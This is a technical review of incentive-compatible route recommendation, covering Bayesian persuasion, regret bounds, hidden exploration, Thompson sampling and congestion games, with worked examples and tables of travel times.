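Lin and colleagues adjust the sender's learning rule to account for how the receiver responds to each message, and they include obedience as a constraint. They also let the sender use messages that don't name an action. The revelation principle implies that recommendations are enough once the receiver understands the sender's rule, but they argue that allowing only recommendations hampers learning, because a receiver who can only follow or ignore an instruction will stop listening after a few bad ones, whereas she can learn how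 to use richer messages. In their experiments, the method worked on a simple persuasion problem about recommendation letters and on a game in which the sender guides the receiver towards goals.

A less strict approach allows some disobedience. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies algorithms meant to transfer experience between related persuasion tasks while limiting how far they violate the obedience conditions. The receiver may have reason to refuse in some rounds, but the share of such rounds approaches zero over time. On a route platform, this would reassure a traveller who could arrive at any time over a long period. It would be much less reassuring to one who knew the platform was new, since the violations might be concentrated in its early days.

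Work on exploration with fixed rewards offers a way to manage this early period. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) studies Thompson sampling, a popular learning algorithm that draws one possible state of the world from its current belief and recommends the best option in that state. The paper describes a result that, under certain assumptions, people will follow the unmodified algorithm once the platform has enough initial samples of every option. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) shows how to collect these samples while keeping the advice worth following. For one important class of problems, it finds that the number of samples needed grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the number of dimensions.

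The platform could also hide a few exploratory recommendations among many for the route that currently looks best. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* uses this idea to turn any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations people will follow, though this multiplies its regret by a constant. On Li and colleagues' changing road, initial samples would soon go out of date, so the platform would have to keep hiding new tests among its ordinary recommendations.

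### Training a neural network to give advice people will follow

Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, include obedience in the training objective. In their system, which they compare to Waze, each participant reports private information, such as an origin and destination, and a neural network chooses recommended plans for everyone at once.

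The training score combines the participants' total welfare with two penalties. The first measures how much a participant could gain by misreporting her information, departing from her recommended plan, or both. The second measures how much she could gain by not using the system. To estimate these gains, Guresti and colleagues train other networks to find profitable departures, then adjust the recommender to make those departures less attractive.

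The tests covered simple repeated games, a lane-changing game and two congestion games. The method's total welfare was competitive with that of methods that assume everyone cooperates, and participants had much less to gain by cheating. Obedience is only approximate, because the penalties discourage profitable departures without ruling them out. A strong departure that the training failed to find would also go unpenalised.

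Guresti and colleagues' system makes all recommendations public, so a leak can't undermine them as it could Li and colleagues' mechanism. But the system coordinates people in an environment that the designer can simulate, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone to explore an uncertain road for the benefit of later travellers. Guresti and colleagues also accept that, without payments, they can't expect to reach the first best.

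## Can a learning algorithm's regret bound guarantee that its advice is followed?

Q-learning doesn't guarantee that travellers will obey. Many other learning algorithms have a regret bound, a proven limit on how much worse their choices can be than some simple alternative. Ramalingam and colleagues show that such a bound can be enough to make travellers comply, in the sense that they could gain only a little by disobeying, as long as they are unsure of their place in line.

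### External regret and swap regret

External regret compares the platform's advice with the single road that would have been best in hindsight. Swap regret compares it with the best rule for replacing each recommended road with another. Let r_t be the road recommended in round t and c_t(a) the cost of road a in that round. Per trip, over T rounds,

external regret = max over roads a of (1/T) Σ_t [c_t(r_t) − c_t(a)], and

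swap regret = max over rules φ of (1/T) Σ_t [c_t(r_t) − c_t(φ(r_t))].

A rule φ assigns a replacement to every recommendation, and the replacement may be the same road. Swap regret is therefore never negative, whereas external regret is negative when following the advice takes less total time than always taking any one road. The table gives invented travel times in minutes for six rounds.

| Round | Advice | Safe road | Road A | Road B |
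|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| 2 | A | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 3 | B | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| 4 | Safe | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| 5 | A | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| 6 | B | 30 | 40 | 25 |

Following the advice takes 155 minutes in total. Always taking road B, the best fixed choice, takes 175 minutes, so the external regret is −20 minutes, or about −3.3 per trip. But a traveller who took B whenever the platform recommended A, and otherwise followed the advice, would need only 145 minutes, so the swap regret is 10 minutes, or about 1.7 per trip.

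### Why zero swap regret means obedience

Suppose a traveller in this example thinks, before hearing any advice, that she is equally likely to be in any of the six rounds. If she then hears "A", she must be in round 2 or 5, and road B would save her 5 minutes in either. This saving equals the swap regret of 1.7 minutes per trip divided by the one-third chance of hearing "A".

In general, zero swap regret means that for every recommended road r and every alternative a, the costs in the rounds with advice r satisfy

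Σ_{t: r_t = r} [c_t(r) − c_t(a)] ≤ 0.

The condition applies to each recommendation separately because φ can change one without changing the others. Obedience requires the same inequality in expectation, given that the traveller has heard r. The regret condition averages over all rounds, while obedience averages over the rounds the traveller thinks she might be in, so the two averages are the same if she considers all rounds equally likely. An algorithm with zero swap regret on every possible sequence of costs would then make her comply whatever she believed about the roads.

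If a traveller thinks she is more likely to be in some rounds than others, the regret in each round must be weighted by the probability she gives it. If she were certain which round she was in, all the weight would fall on that round, and good average performance would not guarantee her good advice in it.

Zero external regret is generally a weaker condition, but Ramalingam and colleagues identify two settings in which the two kinds of regret coincide. In the first, each road's expected reward never changes, so the same road is best after every recommendation and no replacement rule can beat always taking it.

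In the second, there are only two roads, and their rewards may change in any way. As in the two-benchmark test, a traveller who disobeys only one of the two recommendations always takes the same road, so external regret already covers that deviation. When the advice does worse than both fixed roads, swap regret can be up to twice external regret, because reversing every recommendation recovers the losses against both roads. But if external regret is zero or negative, swap regret is zero.

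### From low regret to a small gain from disobeying

No algorithm that has to learn can guarantee zero regret, so Ramalingam and colleagues ask how much a traveller could gain by disobeying an algorithm with low regret. They assume nothing about how rewards actually behave, and an adversary could even choose the rewards after watching the algorithm. They do make assumptions about what travellers believe, but those beliefs may be wrong and may differ between travellers. The designer doesn't need to know what anyone believes about the roads.

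Each traveller has her own probabilities for her place in line. For each road, she sees a chance of at least α that it beats every other road by at least Δ, averaged over the places she might occupy. She also believes that no road's expected reward changes by more than ρ from one round to the next. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The proof divides her gain from disobeying into two parts. If she hears r and takes a instead,

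expected gain = (average loss from advice r, counted over all rounds) / (chance of hearing r).

The numerator is at most S, the algorithm's expected swap regret weighted by her beliefs about her place. The denominator needs a lower limit because, even if the average loss is small, a few people could bear all of it.

Slow movement provides this limit. If road r is better than the others by a clear margin on average, and rewards barely move, then r is better at nearly every moment. Each recommendation of another road adds to the algorithm's regret, so an algorithm with low regret must recommend r most of the time. The traveller thinks there is at least a chance α that r is such a road, so her chance of hearing r is at least

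α[1 − (S + N + 2ρΦ)/Δ].

Φ is the average distance between two places drawn independently from her beliefs, and N allows for luck in the rewards. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of L consecutive places and there are K roads, Φ is about L/3 and N is 2√(2 ln(2K)/L). Dividing S by this chance gives the bound:

gain from disobeying ≤ SΔ / (α[Δ − S − N − 2ρΦ]).

The icy road from the first section satisfies these assumptions. Trips there take between 20 and 50 minutes, and each road has at least a 40 per cent chance of being better by at least 10 minutes. Dividing times by the 30-minute range gives α = 0.4 and Δ = 1/3, and ρ is zero because the condition stays the same. Suppose a traveller could be any of 10,000 people and the algorithm's swap regret is 0.01, or 18 seconds per trip. Then N is 0.033, her chance of hearing each recommendation is at least 0.348, and by disobeying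 she can gain at most 0.029, or about 52 seconds.

The bound is informative only if expected travel times change very slowly. With the same figures, it places no limit on regret once those times can change by more than about 0.08 seconds per trip, or 13 minutes over 10,000 trips.

Algorithms with low swap regret are harder to build when the platform observes only the cost of the road taken. Ramalingam and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem that requires only low external regret. If rewards change slowly, one road stays nearly best throughout the traveller's window, so varying the road with the advice gains little over sticking to one road. The bound is looser because N and 2ρΦ appear in the numerator as well. In the icy road example, the bound rises from 52 seconds to about 3.7 minutes.

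Both theorems show that compliance is an approximate equilibrium, though, as with Li and colleagues' mechanism, it may not be the only one.

### How unsure must travellers be?

A traveller who could be anywhere in a window of L places needs the algorithm's regret to be low within that window. An algorithm could perform well over a year and still give poor advice throughout one week.

Ramalingam and colleagues use an existing algorithm, Exp4.S, that limits external regret on every stretch of consecutive rounds at once. Total regret on a stretch of L rounds is at most a constant times √(TK ln(TK)). Dividing by L bounds the average regret per round, and this bound shrinks towards zero only if L grows faster than √T by enough to outweigh the logarithm.

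They illustrate the scale with a customer who knows her position to within about 500 places, but this is only a rough guide. With a million travellers, two roads and the unspecified constant set to 1, total regret is at most about 5,400. Spread over 1,000 places, that limit is more than 5 per trip, which is useless because costs can't exceed 1. The limit falls to 0.54 per trip over 10,000 places and 0.054 over 100,000.

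A designer who knows roughly how wide the windows are can get a lower limit by tuning the same algorithm to that width. For windows of 10,000 places, the limit is about 0.045 per trip, again with the constant set to 1. But the tuned algorithm no longer guarantees low regret over much longer periods.

Ramalingam and colleagues split a wide window of uncertainty into shorter ones, so that wider uncertainty doesn't require the roads to stay almost the same for longer. A traveller who could be any of a million people can treat herself as being in one of ten blocks of 100,000. If she would comply whichever block she was in, she will also comply without knowing which it is. The roads therefore need to stay almost the same only within each block. Expected rewards can then change at a rate approaching 1/√T per round, whereas without the split they would have to change much more slowly than 1/T.

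### Advice that travellers rarely hear

The guarantee is weakest for rare advice, because average regret is divided by the chance of hearing the recommendation. Suppose a platform sends one traveller in 100 down a road that costs 0.5 more than the alternative. This adds only 0.005 to average regret, but each of these travellers could save 0.5 by taking the alternative. Ramalingam and colleagues acknowledge that regret bounds offer no guarantee for extremely rare advice.

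A traveller has to judge how likely she is to be a tester before she knows what the roads are like. If the risky road is icy, a good algorithm will soon stop recommending it, except to a few testers. But a traveller who is told to take the risky road doesn't know that it is icy. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is clear, in which case nearly everyone is told to take it, so she probably isn't a tester.

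This reasoning fails for a road that travellers think is almost never the best. Its α is close to zero, so a recommendation to take it is probably a test. Low regret can't make travellers accept such advice, even if the platform needs only a few of them to do so.

### Does the theorem cover a road that flips?

Li and colleagues' risky road changes abruptly. In the example with noisy reports, a single flip moves its expected cost by 0.8. With ρ = 0.8, the theorem gives no useful bound for any window longer than a few places.

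Using the constant long-run average cost of 0.5 doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem assumes that rewards are independent across rounds once their expected values are known. Hazards on this road tend to last, so a hazard on one trip makes a hazard on the next more likely.

The requirement that every road could be best also fails over a long window. Across 10,000 trips, the risky road's average cost will almost certainly be close to 0.5. If the safe road costs 0.7, it has practically no chance of being the better fixed choice, even though it is better whenever the risky road is in bad condition. The theorem then gives no lower limit on how often the platform recommends the safe road.

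The first part of the proof still holds, because the limit on average loss applies however fast rewards change. With two roads, low external regret is enough for this part. Only the estimate of how often travellers hear each recommendation depends on slow movement, and in the two-road model one can calculate that frequency directly from the policy.

For the failing Q-learning policy from the previous section, dividing the average loss of 0.0206 by the 71 per cent chance of hearing "risky" gives the 0.029 that a traveller gains by refusing. So an algorithm with low regret would make travellers on a flipping road nearly obedient, as long as neither recommendation was rare. It would do this without being given the chance of a hazard or how long conditions last.

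But low external regret doesn't mean the advice is close to the first best. In the earlier example where one trip revealed the road's condition, a platform that always recommended the safe road would have a cost of 0.4 per trip and no external regret, because always recommending the other road would cost 0.5. Travellers would obey, and the platform would learn nothing. The first best costs 0.310 because it changes roads as conditions change. A platform with low regret on every window would have to follow these changes only if conditions lasted much longer than √T trips, but in the example they last ten trips on average.

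### Hiding the explorer among other travellers

The alternative is to design the algorithm so that every recommendation is worth following. The hidden exploration method in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* does this even if each traveller knows exactly how many travellers came before her.

An example from Kremer and colleagues shows how large a group is needed to hide one explorer. Road 1 saves between −1 and 5 minutes, and road 2 saves between −5 and 5. The first L travellers take road 1. The platform then picks one of the next L at random to test road 2, and recommends to the others in that group whichever road looks better after the first L trips.

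A traveller in the second group may be told "road 2" because road 1 turned out to be slower. Averaged over all cases, this possibility saves her 1/12 of a minute. Otherwise, she is the tester and gives up a better road, which loses her an average of 25/(12L) minutes. The gain and the loss are equal when L = 25, so 24 other travellers are enough to hide one tester.

The test takes up to 50 trips, compared with six under Kremer and colleagues' optimal policy, but the method also works when rewards vary from trip to trip. The platform repeats the second stage until it has enough reports, though noisier reports may require larger groups.

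Once the platform has samples of every road, it can run any bandit algorithm. It gives the algorithm's recommendation to one randomly chosen traveller in each group of L, and recommends to the others the road with the highest expected reward given the data so far. The algorithm learns only from the chosen traveller, so it learns L times more slowly. If its total regret would normally grow in proportion to √t, the bound for this version is √L times as large, plus the regret from collecting the initial samples. For groups of 25, √L is five.

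### Thompson sampling after a warm start

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) proves the result mentioned earlier that travellers will follow ordinary Thompson sampling after enough initial trips on every road. In each round, this algorithm recommends each road with the probability that it is the best, given the data. After these initial trips, the platform no longer needs to hide explorers.

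If travellers would follow the algorithm's advice in one round, they would follow it in every later round, for two reasons. First, judged before any data arrive, the chance that the algorithm recommends road i to a given traveller is the same in every round and equals the initial chance that road i is the best. Second, as data accumulate, the algorithm recommends each road more often when it is good and less often when it is bad. The expected advantage of following the advice therefore never falls.

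If all roads have the same expected reward at the start, the first recommendation is random and the first traveller is indifferent. She complies, and Thompson sampling needs no warm start. Otherwise, the number of samples needed from each road is at most

C ln(1/δ)/ε²,

where C is an unspecified constant, δ is the smallest chance that any road is the best, and ε is the smallest value of E[max(0, μ_i − μ_j)] over all pairs of roads, with μ_i the mean reward of road i. In Kremer and colleagues' example, rescaled so that rewards run from 0 to 1, ε is 0.06 and δ is 0.3. The formula gives about 330 trips on each road, multiplied by C.

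The platform must decide in advance when to switch to Thompson sampling. If it switched as soon as it had enough data, the timing could reveal what it had found. A traveller who knew her position in the sequence might work out that road 2 had done badly and then refuse a recommendation to take it.

Collecting the initial samples can still take a long time. Sellke and Slivkins design an algorithm in which each round of exploration makes more exploration acceptable in the next, so the chance of exploring grows exponentially. For common types of prior, the number of rounds needed grows polynomially with the number of roads but exponentially with the strength of travellers' beliefs, so those who are nearly certain how good each road is are the hardest to persuade.

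### Routes with several turns

On a real route, the road a driver takes now determines which roads she can take next. *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning* (Simchowitz and Slivkins, 2021) uses navigation as an example of this problem. The driver's location is the state, and a policy specifies which way to turn at each location and stage of the trip. The platform recommends a whole policy before she sets out, and she decides once whether to follow it.

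Treating every policy as a separate option is far too slow. With five junctions, two exits from each and three stages, there are 2^15, or 32,768, policies, and the earlier method could need a number of trips that grows exponentially with the number of policies. Simchowitz and Slivkins instead try to visit every reachable combination of junction, exit and stage, of which there are at most 30. When the rewards of these combinations are independent, the number of trips grows at most exponentially with the number of combinations. This is much better, but the number of trips can still be impractical.

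The algorithm plans as if combinations it has explored had small rewards and unexplored ones had large rewards, and it hides the resulting routes among ordinary recommendations. The guarantee compares the suggested policy only with other policies chosen before departure, so a driver who learns something on the way might still want to change her route. The model also gives each driver a fresh copy of the same unchanging network, so it doesn't cover a road whose condition carries over from one traveller to the next.

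### What the designer and travellers must know

Unlike the Thompson sampling result above, the later paper *Geometry Meets Incentives* allows the rewards of different options to be related. Its initial exploration is fast when the options form a ball. Any new information then slightly changes which option looks best, so the platform can gradually steer people in new directions. With a few separate roads, a small amount of information often leaves the best-looking option unchanged, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

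Chakarov and colleagues allow people to have private information and to know only a set of possible priors instead of a single shared one. In one of their examples, no scheme limited to recommendations that people will follow learns well, but a scheme that sends other messages does. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits*, pay people to explore instead of hiding information from them.

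The table compares what the methods without payments require when travellers have no private information. The "limited-knowledge version" is a variant of the hidden-explorer method that uses average rewards instead of Bayesian updating.

| Method | What the designer must know | What travellers must know or believe | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret (Ramalingam and colleagues) | Nothing about travellers' beliefs about the roads, but enough about their uncertainty over place to choose a suitable regret guarantee | The algorithm has low regret, every road could be best, rewards move slowly and their own place is uncertain | Approximate |
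| Hidden explorer (*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*) | The full prior | The same prior and the algorithm | Exact |
| Limited-knowledge version (same paper) | The order of the roads by expected reward, the lowest expected reward to within a factor of two, and an upper limit on one threshold that depends on the prior | Priors may differ, but travellers must agree on the order and know that their own priors meet the conditions | Exact |
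| Thompson sampling (Sellke and Slivkins) | A separate, independent prior for each road | The same priors and the algorithm | Exact after the warm start |
| Whole routes (Simchowitz and Slivkins) | A detailed prior for the whole network | The same prior and the algorithm | Exact among policies chosen before departure |
| Options in a ball (*Geometry Meets Incentives*) | The shared prior | The same prior and the algorithm | Exact during initial exploration |

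The exact methods' guarantee holds even if travellers know their place in line. This makes it stronger but excludes problems like the icy road, where nobody who knows her place will be the first to test the risky road. Sellke and Slivkins give the general condition for getting people to try a road, which is that every other road must have some chance of turning out worse than the initial average of the road being recommended.

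Ramalingam and colleagues describe this condition as weaker than their own, but the icy road meets theirs and not the other.

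## What changes when travellers on the same road slow one another down?

Travellers in Li and colleagues' two-road model always have reason to follow the platform's best policy, but travellers on congested roads may not. In that model, a traveller who always takes the risky road does as well on average as she would if everybody took it. The platform could have sent everybody that way, so its best policy must do at least as well. On a congested road, she can do better than she would if everybody took it. The road may be fast only because the platform keeps most people off it, and a traveller who ignores the advice can use it at that speed. She slows everyone else on it slightly, but she doesn't take that delay into account.

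To isolate the effect of congestion, suppose the platform knows the condition of every road, so it doesn't need to explore. Travellers know only the odds of each condition and the platform's policy. They all set out at once, and each is too small a part of the traffic to change travel times alone. The platform now hides information to spread out the traffic rather than to gather reports.

### Obedience when traffic matters

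Let f_r be the share of travellers the platform sends down road r, and let C_r(f) be that road's travel time under the split f. Both can depend on the roads' condition. Travellers follow the advice if, for every pair of roads r and q,

E[f_r (C_r(f) − C_q(f))] ≤ 0.

This is the usual obedience condition, weighted by flow because a traveller is more likely to hear "take road r" when the platform is telling many people to take it. Zhu and Savla (2020), in *Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation*, derive it from Bayes' rule: after hearing r, she multiplies the prior probability of each combination of road conditions and split by the flow f_r, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Her advice is therefore evidence about how many others received the same advice, as well as about the road.

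This evidence can be enough to make a traveller reject the platform's advice. *Implementing the Wisdom of Waze* (Vasserman, Feldman and Hassidim, 2015) considers two roads that travellers can't tell apart. One takes half an hour whatever its traffic, and the other takes x hours when a share x of the travellers use it. In the first best, which minimises average travel time, a quarter of them take the second road, which then takes 15 minutes, and the rest take the first.

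A traveller told to go left doesn't know whether she is in the large group or the small one, but she is three times as likely to be in the large one, so the left road is probably the slow one. She expects the trip to take 26.25 minutes if she goes left and 18.75 if she goes right, so she goes right. Travellers will follow the advice only if it splits them evenly between the roads, and the trip then takes 30 minutes on average.

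### A risky road that gets congested

The following example is original to this report. The safe road takes 1 unit of time however many people use it. The risky road takes x + d, where x is the share of travellers on it, and d is 0 when the road is in good condition and D when it is in bad condition. The two conditions are equally likely, and D is at least 1.

When the risky road is good, a traveller who moves onto it saves 1 − x but adds a total of x to the trips of those already there. The two effects balance at x = 0.5, so in the first best half the travellers use each road and the average trip takes 0.75. When the risky road is bad, it takes at least 1 even if it is empty, so in the first best nobody uses it and the average trip takes 1. Over both conditions, the average is 0.875.

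If the platform reveals the risky road's condition, everyone takes that road when it is good, because it is faster than the safe road until all of them are on it. When it is bad, everyone takes the safe road. The travel time is 1 in both cases. If the platform reveals nothing, travellers use the risky road until its expected time reaches 1, or avoid it altogether if D is 2 or more. Average travel time is therefore 1 under both full disclosure and no disclosure.

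Suppose instead that the platform privately recommends the first-best split. Anyone who hears "risky" knows that the road is good and will take 0.5, so she complies. The condition for those who hear "safe" is

½ × ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × 1 × (1 − D) ≤ 0,

which holds when D is at least 1.25. Half the travellers hear "safe" when the risky road is good, and all of them hear it when the road is bad, so a traveller who hears "safe" thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the road is bad. If D is 1, she expects the risky road to take ⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 1 = 0.833. She ignores the advice, and the first best fails.

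With two roads, the flow-weighted condition can be rewritten as a two-benchmark test. Because the shares add up to 1, travellers obey exactly when the policy's average time is no higher than E[C_safe(f)] and no higher than E[C_risky(f)]. Both benchmarks now use the travel times that the policy itself creates. At D = 1, the first best averages 0.875, but a single traveller who always took the risky road while the others complied would average 0.75. The first best therefore fails the test, even though it is faster on average than sending everyone down the risky road, which would average 1.5.

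### The best advice that travellers will follow

At D = 1, the platform has to give up part of the gain. Let a be the share it sends down the risky road in good condition and b the share in bad condition. The average time is

1 − ½[a(1 − a) − b²],

and travellers who hear "safe" comply if

(1 − a)² ≤ b(1 − b).

If b is zero, a has to be 1, which is the same as full disclosure. The platform must therefore send a few people down the risky road when it is bad in order to keep anyone off it when it is good. With nobody on it, the bad road takes exactly as long as the safe one, so a traveller told "safe" can't lose by trying the risky road. If a share b of travellers is on it, the bad road takes 1 + b, so she could lose time by switching. Each traveller sent there loses b, so their total loss is b², which is tiny when b is small.

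The best values are a = 0.646 and b = 0.146, with an average of 0.896. This achieves about 83 per cent of the first-best saving compared with saying nothing. Travellers who hear "risky" expect to spend 0.74 and are willing to comply.

| D | Share on the risky road when good | Share when bad | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.646 | 0.146 | 0.896 |
| 1.1 | 0.611 | 0.061 | 0.886 |
| 1.2 | 0.553 | 0 | 0.876 |
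| 1.25 or more | 0.500 | 0 | 0.875 |

Travellers are better off on average when the bad condition is worse, because the platform sends few or none of them onto a road in that condition. A greater risk of delay also makes its advice that a road is safe more convincing.

Varying the split at random within each condition wouldn't help the platform here. Zhu and Savla prove that, on two roads whose travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, one fixed split per condition is as good as any private scheme. Both the total travel time and the gain from disobeying curve upwards as the split changes, so replacing a random split with its average never raises either. With more roads, the gain from disobeying need not have this shape, so random splits may be useful.

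### Private and public signals

A public signal, such as a roadside sign, gives everybody the same message. In the example, no public signal can save any time. Whatever the message, travellers join the risky road until its expected time reaches 1, or avoid it if they expect it to take longer than 1 even when empty, so their expected time is always 1. Private recommendations can improve on this because they send people with the same interests down different roads while leaving each of them unsure what the others heard. Under the first-best policy, a traveller told to take the safe road would switch if she learned that someone else had been sent down the risky one, because she would then know that the risky road was good.

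Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025) apply Bayesian persuasion to traffic in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, first presented in 2017, and show that well-chosen information can reduce congestion. *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (Cianfanelli, Ambrogio and Como, 2023) credits them as the first to study the problem. It reports that their examples show public signals, including full disclosure, can do worse than private ones.

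Zhu and Savla prove that private signals are never worse than public ones. If a public message leads 70 per cent of travellers to take one road and 30 per cent to take the other, the platform can withhold the message and privately recommend the roads in those proportions. Travellers still comply, for the same reason that a recommendation alone can replace any more detailed message. Public signals can't always do as well as private ones, as the example shows.

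Full disclosure and silence don't always produce the same average travel time. Vasserman and colleagues describe 1,000 drivers choosing between two roads that look alike. A clear road takes x/1000 hours when x drivers use it, and a road with an accident takes an hour. Without information, half the drivers take each road, which happens to minimise average travel time. With full disclosure, if only one road has an accident, everybody takes the other, which then also takes an hour. If each road independently has a 20 per cent chance of an accident, the average trip takes 36 minutes under silence and about 41 under full disclosure.

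*On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria* (2024) notes that in other cases, total travel time can be arbitrarily higher when drivers are told nothing than when they are told everything. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como, 2025) identifies a class of networks where the two policies lead to exactly the same total travel time. In these networks, travel times rise linearly with traffic, the condition affects only how long an empty road takes, and travellers use every route under both policies.

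A private scheme also needs a rule for who receives which recommendation. Ambrogio and colleagues call a policy fair if everyone making the same journey has the same chance of receiving each recommendation. One fair method is to place the travellers around a circle, spin it at random and tell those who land in a certain arc to take the risky road. The length of the arc fixes the share of travellers sent to that road exactly, and everyone has the same chance of landing in it. In the first-best scheme with D at 1.25 or more, travellers told to take the risky road spend half as long on the road as the others, but everyone has the same expected travel time of 0.875 before the recommendations are assigned.

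### How far from the first best?

Vasserman and colleagues measure the loss with the mediation ratio. For a given set of beliefs about the roads, they take the average travel time under the best advice that travellers will follow, and divide it by the first-best time. The mediation ratio is the largest value of this fraction over all the cases the model allows. It can't exceed the price of anarchy under full disclosure, because the platform can always recommend the roads that fully informed travellers would choose.

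| Travel times | Number of roads | Mediation ratio | Price of anarchy under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in a straight line with traffic | 2 | 8/7, or about 1.14 | 4/3 |
| Rise in a straight line with traffic | m | 4m/(3m + 1) | 4/3 |
| Never fall as traffic grows | m | m | Unlimited |

The example with two indistinguishable roads is the worst case for two straight-line roads, since 30 minutes is 8/7 of the first best of 26.25 minutes. With ten such roads, the worst-case ratio rises to 40/31, or about 1.29, so the platform loses most of its worst-case advantage over full disclosure.

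The ratio of m comes from roads that jam suddenly. Suppose each of two roads takes no time if fewer than half of the travellers use it and an hour otherwise. The first best sends slightly less than half down one road and the rest down the other, which jams, so the average trip takes just over 30 minutes. But a traveller who follows this advice is slightly more likely than not to be in the jam, so she would do better to choose a road at random, which gives her an even chance of avoiding it. Travellers will therefore follow the advice only if it splits them equally, and then both roads jam and every trip takes an hour.

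These limits apply only when the roads look alike to travellers beforehand. In Pigou's example, travellers know which road is which and how long each will take, so the platform has no information it can use to influence them. It can do no better than the selfish outcome, where total travel time is 4/3 times the first best even though there are only two roads. In the original example at D = 1, travellers also know which road is risky, but they don't know its condition, and the best advice brings total travel time to only about 1.02 times the first best.

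### When private recommendations reach the first best

Cianfanelli and colleagues find an exact condition for two roads with travel times a₁f₁ + b₁ and a₂f₂ + b₂. The slopes a₁ and a₂ are known, and only the empty-road times b₁ and b₂ vary. Let z = b₁ − b₂. If the first best uses both roads in every condition, travellers will follow it exactly when

−E[z²]/(2a₁) ≤ E[z] ≤ E[z²]/(2a₂).

The condition follows from the first best's effect on travel times. An extra traveller on road 1 spends a₁f₁ + b₁ and adds a₁f₁ to the others' total travel time, so she raises the group's total by 2a₁f₁ + b₁. The first best equalises this increase across the two roads. Their travel times then differ by z/2, half the difference when both roads are empty. Selfish travellers would equalise the travel times if they could see z.

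A traveller told to take road 1 therefore loses z/2 by complying, or gains if z is negative. She knows that the platform sends more people down road 1 when z is low, so being told to take it is evidence that z is low. The more z varies, the stronger this evidence is. If z never varied, the advice would be uninformative, and whenever the first best left one road slower than the other, travellers sent down the slower road would refuse.

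Ambrogio and colleagues give a numerical example in which each road's travel time rises one for one with its share of the traffic. When empty, one road takes 2 and the other takes 1.8 + v or 1.8 − v with equal chance. Full disclosure and silence both give an average travel time of 2.4, whatever the value of v. The first best gives 2.395 − v²/8, and travellers follow it when v is at least 0.6. For smaller positive v, the best private advice still beats both disclosure and silence but falls short of the first best. Even at v = 0.8, the largest value they consider, the best advice cuts the average time by only about 3.5 per cent.

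The condition doesn't cover the original example when D is above 1, because nobody then uses the risky road when it is in bad condition. But travellers in that example still follow the first best once D reaches 1.25. Cianfanelli and colleagues also find that travellers will follow the first best in another case outside their condition, where each road's empty time is independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This holds whatever the known slopes are.

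With more than two roads, advice to take one road can be good evidence that another is better. Ambrogio and colleagues consider three roads that take the same time on average when empty. A common disruption h, which can be positive or negative and averages zero, adds h to the travel time on road 1 and wh to the travel time on road 2. Road 3 is unaffected. If w lies between 1 and 2, the platform cannot achieve the first best because travellers told to take road 1 prefer road 2.

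Suppose w is 1.5. The first best sends slightly more people down road 1 when h is negative, so a traveller told to take road 1 infers that h is probably negative. But a negative h cuts the travel time on road 2 by more than on road 1, so she takes road 2 instead. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that travellers will follow the first best on any number of separate roads if the empty-road times have the same average and are uncorrelated, and if the first best uses every road in every condition.

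Even this isn't enough when routes share stretches of road. In another example, four routes cross a small network, and only one stretch has an uncertain travel time. When that stretch is in worse condition, the first best sends fewer people down one of the routes that avoid it, because of how the routes overlap. Advice to take that route therefore signals that the uncertain stretch is in good condition, so travellers who receive the advice switch to the route that uses the stretch.

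### When only some travellers receive advice

Some travellers don't use the platform. *Information Design for Regulating Traffic Flows under Uncertain Network State* (2019) models this with two roads, one of which may have an incident, and a signal that reaches only part of the traffic. Zhu and Savla study the same problem with private recommendations. In their model, travellers who don't participate know the platform's policy but receive no advice, so they choose the road that is best on average and can't respond to the day's conditions.

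Zhu and Savla prove that if the platform uses one fixed split per condition and adjusts its advice to the participation rate, higher participation never raises the lowest total time the platform can achieve. When someone joins, the platform can leave the traffic unchanged by telling her to take the road she would have taken anyway, and switch to other advice only if that lowers the total time.

Zhu and Savla's numerical example has five units of traffic and two roads. In one condition, which has a 60 per cent chance, the travel times on the roads are 5 + 4f₁ and 25 + 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the amounts of traffic on each. In the other, they are 20 + f₁ and 15 + 2f₂. The table gives total travel times calculated from these functions. For the best signals, the calculation also uses the traffic splits that Zhu and Savla report.

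| Travellers who receive the signal | Full disclosure | Best public signal | Best private advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 113.3 | 113.3 | 113.3 |
| 25% | 112.9 | 112.9 | 111.3 |
| 50% | 115.2 | 113.3 | 109.7 |
| 100% | 118.3 | 113.3 | 109.7 |

The first best for these functions is 107.5. (Zhu and Savla give 83.33, which doesn't fit the travel times they state.)

Telling a quarter of the travellers everything helps a little, because they move to the better road without overloading it. When half are told, too many move, and the platform does best by sending no public signal. With private advice, the platform can avoid this by redirecting only as many people as needed. Private advice achieves its best result with half the travellers participating, and the other half can keep taking the first road every day without doing any harm.

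A platform that didn't adjust its advice might lose this advantage, because a recommendation that works when a quarter of travellers receive it could cause a jam if everyone did. The pattern for public signals also depends on the network. When Zhu and Savla tested a network with a connecting road between two routes, full disclosure was the best public signal at every participation rate.

The best private advice for a real city would be difficult to compute. Zhu and Savla limit the number of splits the platform has to consider, but the limit grows quickly with the number of routes. In their tests on small networks of separate roads, the computing time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of roads.

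### Can travellers get stuck ignoring the advice?

A platform that learns from its users can get stuck giving worthless advice if everybody refuses to try the risky road. This can't happen to a platform that already knows the roads' condition, because its information doesn't depend on whether anyone follows its advice.

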